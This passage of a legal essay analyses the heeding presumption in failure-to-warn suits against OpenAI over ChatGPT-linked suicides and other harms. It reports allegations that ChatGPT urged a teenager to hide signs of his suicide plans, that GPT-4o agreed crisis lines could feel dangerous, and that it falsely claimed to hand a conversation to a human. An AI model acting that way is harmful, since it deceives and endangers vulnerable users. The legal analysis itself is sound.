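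If OpenAI has no such evidence about him, the presumption should hold. His parents would still need a doctor to testify that he would probably have survived without the Xanax, because the presumption covers only what he would have done if he had been warned.

### The pastor who put off seeing a doctor

In a suit covered by Law360, a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's mix of medical advice and spiritual guidance for his delay in seeing a doctor. He survived his pulmonary embolism, so he can testify about what he would have done if warned, although some judges would exclude that testimony as speculation.

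He needed a warning that the chatbot can mistake an emergency for something minor, and that certain symptoms need a doctor the same day. Following it would have taken a few hours and left him with a medical bill. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would have helped less, since a pastor may well trust medical advice more when it comes with religious encouragement he already agrees with.

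The best evidence for either side is probably in his medical records. If he had always gone to the doctor promptly before he started using ChatGPT, a jury could easily believe he would have gone this time. If he had put off care for years, OpenAI could argue a warning would have made no difference. He filed the suit in California but lives in Florida, so his lawyers have a reason to ask the court to apply Florida law. The question is unsettled there, and the remark in *Sta-Rite* at least helps him.

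### Adam Raine and the messages urging him to get help

OpenAI relies on ChatGPT's repeated advice to Adam Raine to get help, but that advice overlaps very little with the warnings his parents say were missing. The table compares those warnings, from Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, with what he could have learned from a message urging him to seek help.

| Warning the family says was missing | Would a message urging him to seek help have conveyed it? |
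|---|---|
| Users can become psychologically dependent on the chatbot | No |
| The chatbot should not replace human relationships | Partly, if the message named people he could talk to |
| Its safeguards weaken over long conversations | No |
| OpenAI no longer has it refuse all discussion of suicide | No |
| Age limits, and how parents can monitor use | No, and his parents could not see the messages |

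In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" (quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). The company also says he tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

OpenAI has a strong argument under *Saenz*. A user who ignored an instruction that would have prevented the injury doesn't get the presumption, and acting on any of more than 100 messages might have saved Adam's life. The messages were much harder to miss than a plate on a truck's doorjamb, because they were in the replies he was reading.

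But the plate in *Saenz* always listed the same maximum weight, whereas Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT both urged him to seek help and drew him away from the people who could have provided it. According to their complaint, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. If General Motors had also put a speaker in the cab that told drivers the truck could take a little more weight, the Texas court would hardly have blamed drivers for exceeding the limit on the plate.

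That allegation also helps his parents with the presumption, because a boy who wants someone to stop him has at least some wish to be safe. It is evidence that a warning might have influenced him, though it doesn't prove that he would have followed a written one.

The published counts don't show which side is right. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. If 100 of those messages had each received advice to get help, the other 277, nearly three in four, would have received none. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's count of such advice is above 100, and some of the advice may have followed messages that the system didn't flag. The figure of 1,275 is also weaker evidence against OpenAI than it appears, because replies that told him to call the national crisis line, which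 has "suicide" in its name, could have added to the total.

A jury would need to read what came after each message. If ChatGPT told him to call a crisis line and kept to that advice when he resisted, he ignored a warning. If it soon went back to acting as his confidant, the later replies undid the warning. Both could have happened at different times over the seven months. The Raines also allege that the crisis-line messages gave a false impression of safety while the conversations about suicide continued. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a similar allegation in another of the coordinated cases, over the death of Zane Shamblin, 23. That complaint alleges that ChatGPT falsely claimed to be handing the conversation to a human.

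*Chandler*, the airbag case, gives the family a second answer to *Saenz*. The father in *Chandler* kept the presumption even though he had read none of Ford's warnings, because the label may not have covered his son. Similarly, advice to call a crisis line didn't cover the risk that the chatbot itself was making Adam worse. But the advice could have saved him whether or not he understood that risk, so a court that cares more about the result than the wording would side with OpenAI on this point.

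Adam's efforts to get around the safeguards, if OpenAI proves them, are good evidence that he would have ignored a warning by the time he made them. They are much weaker evidence of how he would have responded in September 2024, when he was using ChatGPT for geometry and chemistry homework. A warning about dependency could have reached him then, months before the crisis. OpenAI replies that the trouble began earlier, and Claims Journal (2025) quotes its statement that Adam told the chatbot he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT." If so, a warning addressed to vulnerable users would have applied to him from his first day on ChatGPT, but he might also have died without it, and the presumption doesn't help his parents prove otherwise.

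#### The terms of use

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its rules against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. These rules, like any usage policy, are a poor substitute for a warning.

The rule might still support a defense of misuse, but makers have to warn about misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI had built a system to detect messages about self-harm. If the jury finds Adam partly at fault, California law reduces the damages but does not bar the claim, much like the maritime law in *Pavlides*. A jury would be unlikely to assign much of the blame to a suicidal 16-year-old for breaking a website's terms.

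#### Whether warned parents would have acted

The Raines' best argument about causation is their allegation that adequate warnings would have let them prevent or monitor their son Adam's use of GPT-4o. Unlike Adam, they can testify, and they had an obvious motive to protect him. The federal court in *Garcia* accepted a similar allegation at the pleading stage.

Adam's parents would have to show how the warning would have reached them. Nothing on Adam's screen was addressed to them, and they couldn't see his conversations. OpenAI could have asked minors for a parent's email address when they signed up. It could also have shown a notice on the payment page, since Adam had a paid subscription and parents often pay for those.

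The warning's content also matters, because parents hear general advice such as "monitor your child's use" about every app. The complaint alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation." A parent told specifically that a homework tool would now stay in a conversation about suicide would probably have reacted.

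OpenAI anticipates this argument in its answer, where it also blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress." OpenAI can argue that if the people around Adam missed signs they could see, they would have missed a notice too. That isn't very persuasive without proof of what those people saw. Parents can overlook a teenager's mood and still act on a plain statement that a product is dangerous.

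It is less certain that the parents could have saved Adam by acting on a warning. OpenAI introduced parental controls only after his death, so in 2024 their options were to read his chats or take ChatGPT away, and a determined 16-year-old can find another device. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a jury thinks it 80 percent likely that the parents would have acted on a warning, and 60 percent likely that acting would have saved him. The chance of both is 48 percent, just short of the more than 50 percent they need. If the law presumes that they would have acted, the chance is 60 percent and they win. The presumption can therefore decide a case even when the parents would very likely have acted, although a jury that considered each step separately would find for them without it.

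### Alice Carrier

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed by a legal advocacy group and two law firms, demands warnings about dependency and against using GPT-4o in place of human relationships.

Her case is weaker than the Raines' on whether anyone would have heeded a warning. Alice was an adult who lived in a different province from her mother, so no parent could have taken ChatGPT away. The complaint alleges only that adequate warnings would have let her "make an informed decision" about using it, and she might have decided to carry on. Sam Pavlides could have kept his boat and added a pump, but it is harder to name a similar precaution for someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort. She might have limited her use, or told a friend or therapist about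 it and asked them to say if it seemed to be doing harm.

The complaint also concedes that Alice knew she was talking to a machine but still felt the connection was real. She would have learned nothing new from a reminder that ChatGPT is an AI, like those California now requires for minors. She would have learned more from a warning that the chatbot might come to agree with her about things that were dangerous to her.

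Her mother has the better case, though, on whether the conversation undid the warnings. In March 2024, when Alice first asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT told her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline and consider therapy. The complaint describes its replies for the rest of that year as appropriate. By the summer of 2025, when she said she didn't want to call a crisis line, GPT-4o allegedly agreed with her and told her that such lines could feel dangerous. That reply contradicted the particular warning OpenAI would want to rely on. A court could hardly hold the 2024 advice against Alice if the same product later talked her out of following it.

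Her mother's lawyers suggest that this change harmed her, since she survived 2024, when the model gave better replies. Her history alone can't establish that, because a painful breakup in January 2025 came between the two periods. The comparison also supports the defective design claim more than the failure-to-warn claim, because the model's answers allegedly changed while no notice was added or removed.

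### The coordinated California proceeding

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court brought together twelve suits, including the Raine case, from four California counties as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the move. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, the woman killed by her son.

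The order paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. This helps explain why nobody has ruled on the warning claims. By late July, OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the new judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

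The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the cases have most of their issues in common. The cases do share the questions of whether ChatGPT is a product, what OpenAI knew and whether its notices were adequate. They have much less in common on heeding, because each family has to show what a different person would have done. But Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin are suing over harm they say they suffered personally, so a jury can hear from them directly.

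Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. Like Florida's suit, these cases may therefore hardly depend on whether users would have heeded a warning.

### Why the presumption fails for malicious users

Suppose a chat service warns a man planning a poisoning that its answers could help him kill someone. To protect his victim, he would have to abandon a plan he made because he wants her dead. The warning describes a risk to someone else, and the presumption in *Pavlides* gives no reason to think he would reduce that risk.

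A poisoner might well heed a warning about a risk to himself, such as a warning that the poison can pass through the skin. He would then wear gloves, and his victim would be no safer. She might even be in more danger, since a poisoner who avoids hurting himself is more likely to succeed.

The developer would need little rebuttal evidence of its own, because the victim will usually have to prove that the attack was deliberate to explain how she was hurt. That proof also shows that the attacker was not trying to prevent harm. In Texas, the presumption would then disappear. In North Dakota, the maker has to prove that the user would probably have ignored a warning, and the attack itself would supply most of that proof.

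### Sam Pavlides's passengers

The boat case complicates this because three of the four men who died were passengers. Sam Pavlides had bought the boat, and the salesman gave him the manual, but the Fifth Circuit drew no distinction between his estate and the passengers' estates. In its footnote on the presumption, the court considered only what Pavlides might have done with a warning. If he had bought another boat or fitted an alarm, his friends would probably have lived too.

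So the presumption can help people who would never have seen the warning. On a cautious reading, it helps them only if they share the danger with the person who would have read the warning, as the passengers did, because an owner who installs a pump to save himself also saves everyone aboard, even if he doesn't care about them.

Other cases support a broader reading, in which the presumption also covers people who would have acted to protect someone else. In *Reyes*, the vaccine threatened a baby, and the court presumed that her mother would have acted on a warning. In *Chandler*, the airbag threatened a boy, and the court applied the presumption to his father. In *Saenz*, the Texas court refused to apply the presumption because nobody at either company had read the plate. It didn't object that the people who should have read it were not the ones who died.

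The most sensible rule that fits these cases lets an injured third party use the presumption if the person who should have received the warning had a strong reason to prevent the injury. Fear for oneself, love for a child and responsibility for employees would all count, but an attacker has no such reason to protect his victim.

Suzanne Adams's case tests this rule because her estate and that of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, are both suing over his use of ChatGPT. According to the Daily Journal (2026), the state suit centers on whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's killing of his mother, and the federal suit on whether it contributed to his suicide. By the time he killed her, a warning about chatbots' tendency to agree with users was unlikely to stop him. But if he would have heeded one months earlier, to protect his own grip on reality, it would have protected his mother too, much as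 it would have protected the passengers. Her estate therefore has a better claim to the presumption than the victim of a user who was never mistaken, but the estate would have to show that Soelberg was once well enough to take a warning seriously.

#### Deployers

Deployers are often in a good position to protect other people. Suppose a developer knows that its model often misstates children's doses but doesn't tell a pharmacy chain that uses it to answer customers. A parent relies on a wrong dose, and a child is hurt. If warned, the chain could have blocked such questions or passed them to a pharmacist. It would also have had good reason to, since it would otherwise face lawsuits and lose customers.

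The developer would look for evidence that this pharmacy would have gone ahead even with a warning. An internal email in which managers accepted a similar risk to meet a launch date would be very damaging to the parent's case. Proof that the developer had disclosed the problem in a system card that nobody at the pharmacy opened would be too, because the pharmacy would then resemble the paving contractor in *Saenz*. The parent could reply that a sentence deep in a long technical document is too inconspicuous to count as a warning. Texas courts also don't apply the presumption when a doctor prescribes a drug, and a developer could argue that a pharmacist who reviews the answers plays a similar role.

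Victims of malicious users also have their most plausible claim to the presumption when the developer failed to warn a deployer. For example, a company might run a chemistry assistant on somebody else's model without knowing that the developer's filters don't work in that setup. If a customer uses the assistant to make a poison, the victim could argue that the company would have added its own filter if warned. That is easy to believe, because the company doesn't want to help a poisoner. But the presumption doesn't cover what the customer would have done once blocked. The victim must also prove that the filter would have stopped him, and he could have tried a different service the same afternoon.

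#### Parents

The rule fits the parent of a minor in crisis about as well as it could fit anyone. The same reasoning could extend to the parent of a minor planning violence, because most parents would want to protect the other children as well as their own.

The presumption that warning parents would have saved a user weakens quickly as the user grows up. The student at Merced was 19, and his parents knew that he used ChatGPT but had little reason to see it as a threat. If OpenAI had warned them, they could have talked to him or stopped paying for things, but they couldn't have taken his phone. Their motive was as strong as the Raines', but they had much less control over him. A court should consider both motive and control before it applies the presumption.

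### Chat logs as evidence of what a user would have done

Courts adopted the presumption mainly because they lacked evidence of whether a user would have heeded a warning, and a chat service's records may supply that evidence. If the records showed that a user had skipped a drug each time ChatGPT warned him about it, his family would have little need for the presumption.

Logs can also mislead, because a user may respond very differently to different kinds of caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a log contains 120 cautions. A hundred told the user to talk to a professional, and he followed 5. The other 20 described a particular danger, such as a drug combination, and he followed 15. He therefore followed 75 percent of the kind of warning his family says was missing, but his overall rate of about 17 percent (20 out of 120) could be mistaken for proof that he ignored warnings.

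Either side could choose excerpts from that log to support its case, and the parties in *Raine* are already arguing about selection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the family quoted only parts of the conversations, so it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Even a complete record, though clearly better than excerpts, can omit how a user responded to a warning. If he read the warning, called his sister and never told ChatGPT about the call, the transcript would make him look as if he had ignored the warning.

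Families sometimes have access to the user's conversations. Alice Carrier's mother did, so she could plead that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times over a year and a half. The company holds the rest of the evidence, including which notices appeared on the user's screen, how its systems scored each message, and any experiments on whether its warnings work. People hurt by someone else's use of a chatbot are in the worst position, because they have no right to open the user's account. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, access to the shooter's conversations has required litigation.

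Replacing the presumption with logs would therefore give developers much control over the evidence. It would also reward companies for keeping fewer records. Ramakrishnan worries about the same incentive in testing. It would be better to let complete logs support or rebut the presumption, and to keep the presumption for cases where evidence is missing. If a developer deletes relevant logs after learning of an injury, or refuses to produce its studies of its own warnings, a court should treat the presumption as unrebutted. California doesn't have the presumption, but its juries may already draw conclusions against a party that deliberately hides or destroys evidence.

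A developer should not lose merely because a user erased his chats, since people have good reasons to keep conversations about their health private. It also should not lose merely because it never had the chats, as when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer. The only log may then be on that computer, and the user's family may have to produce it.
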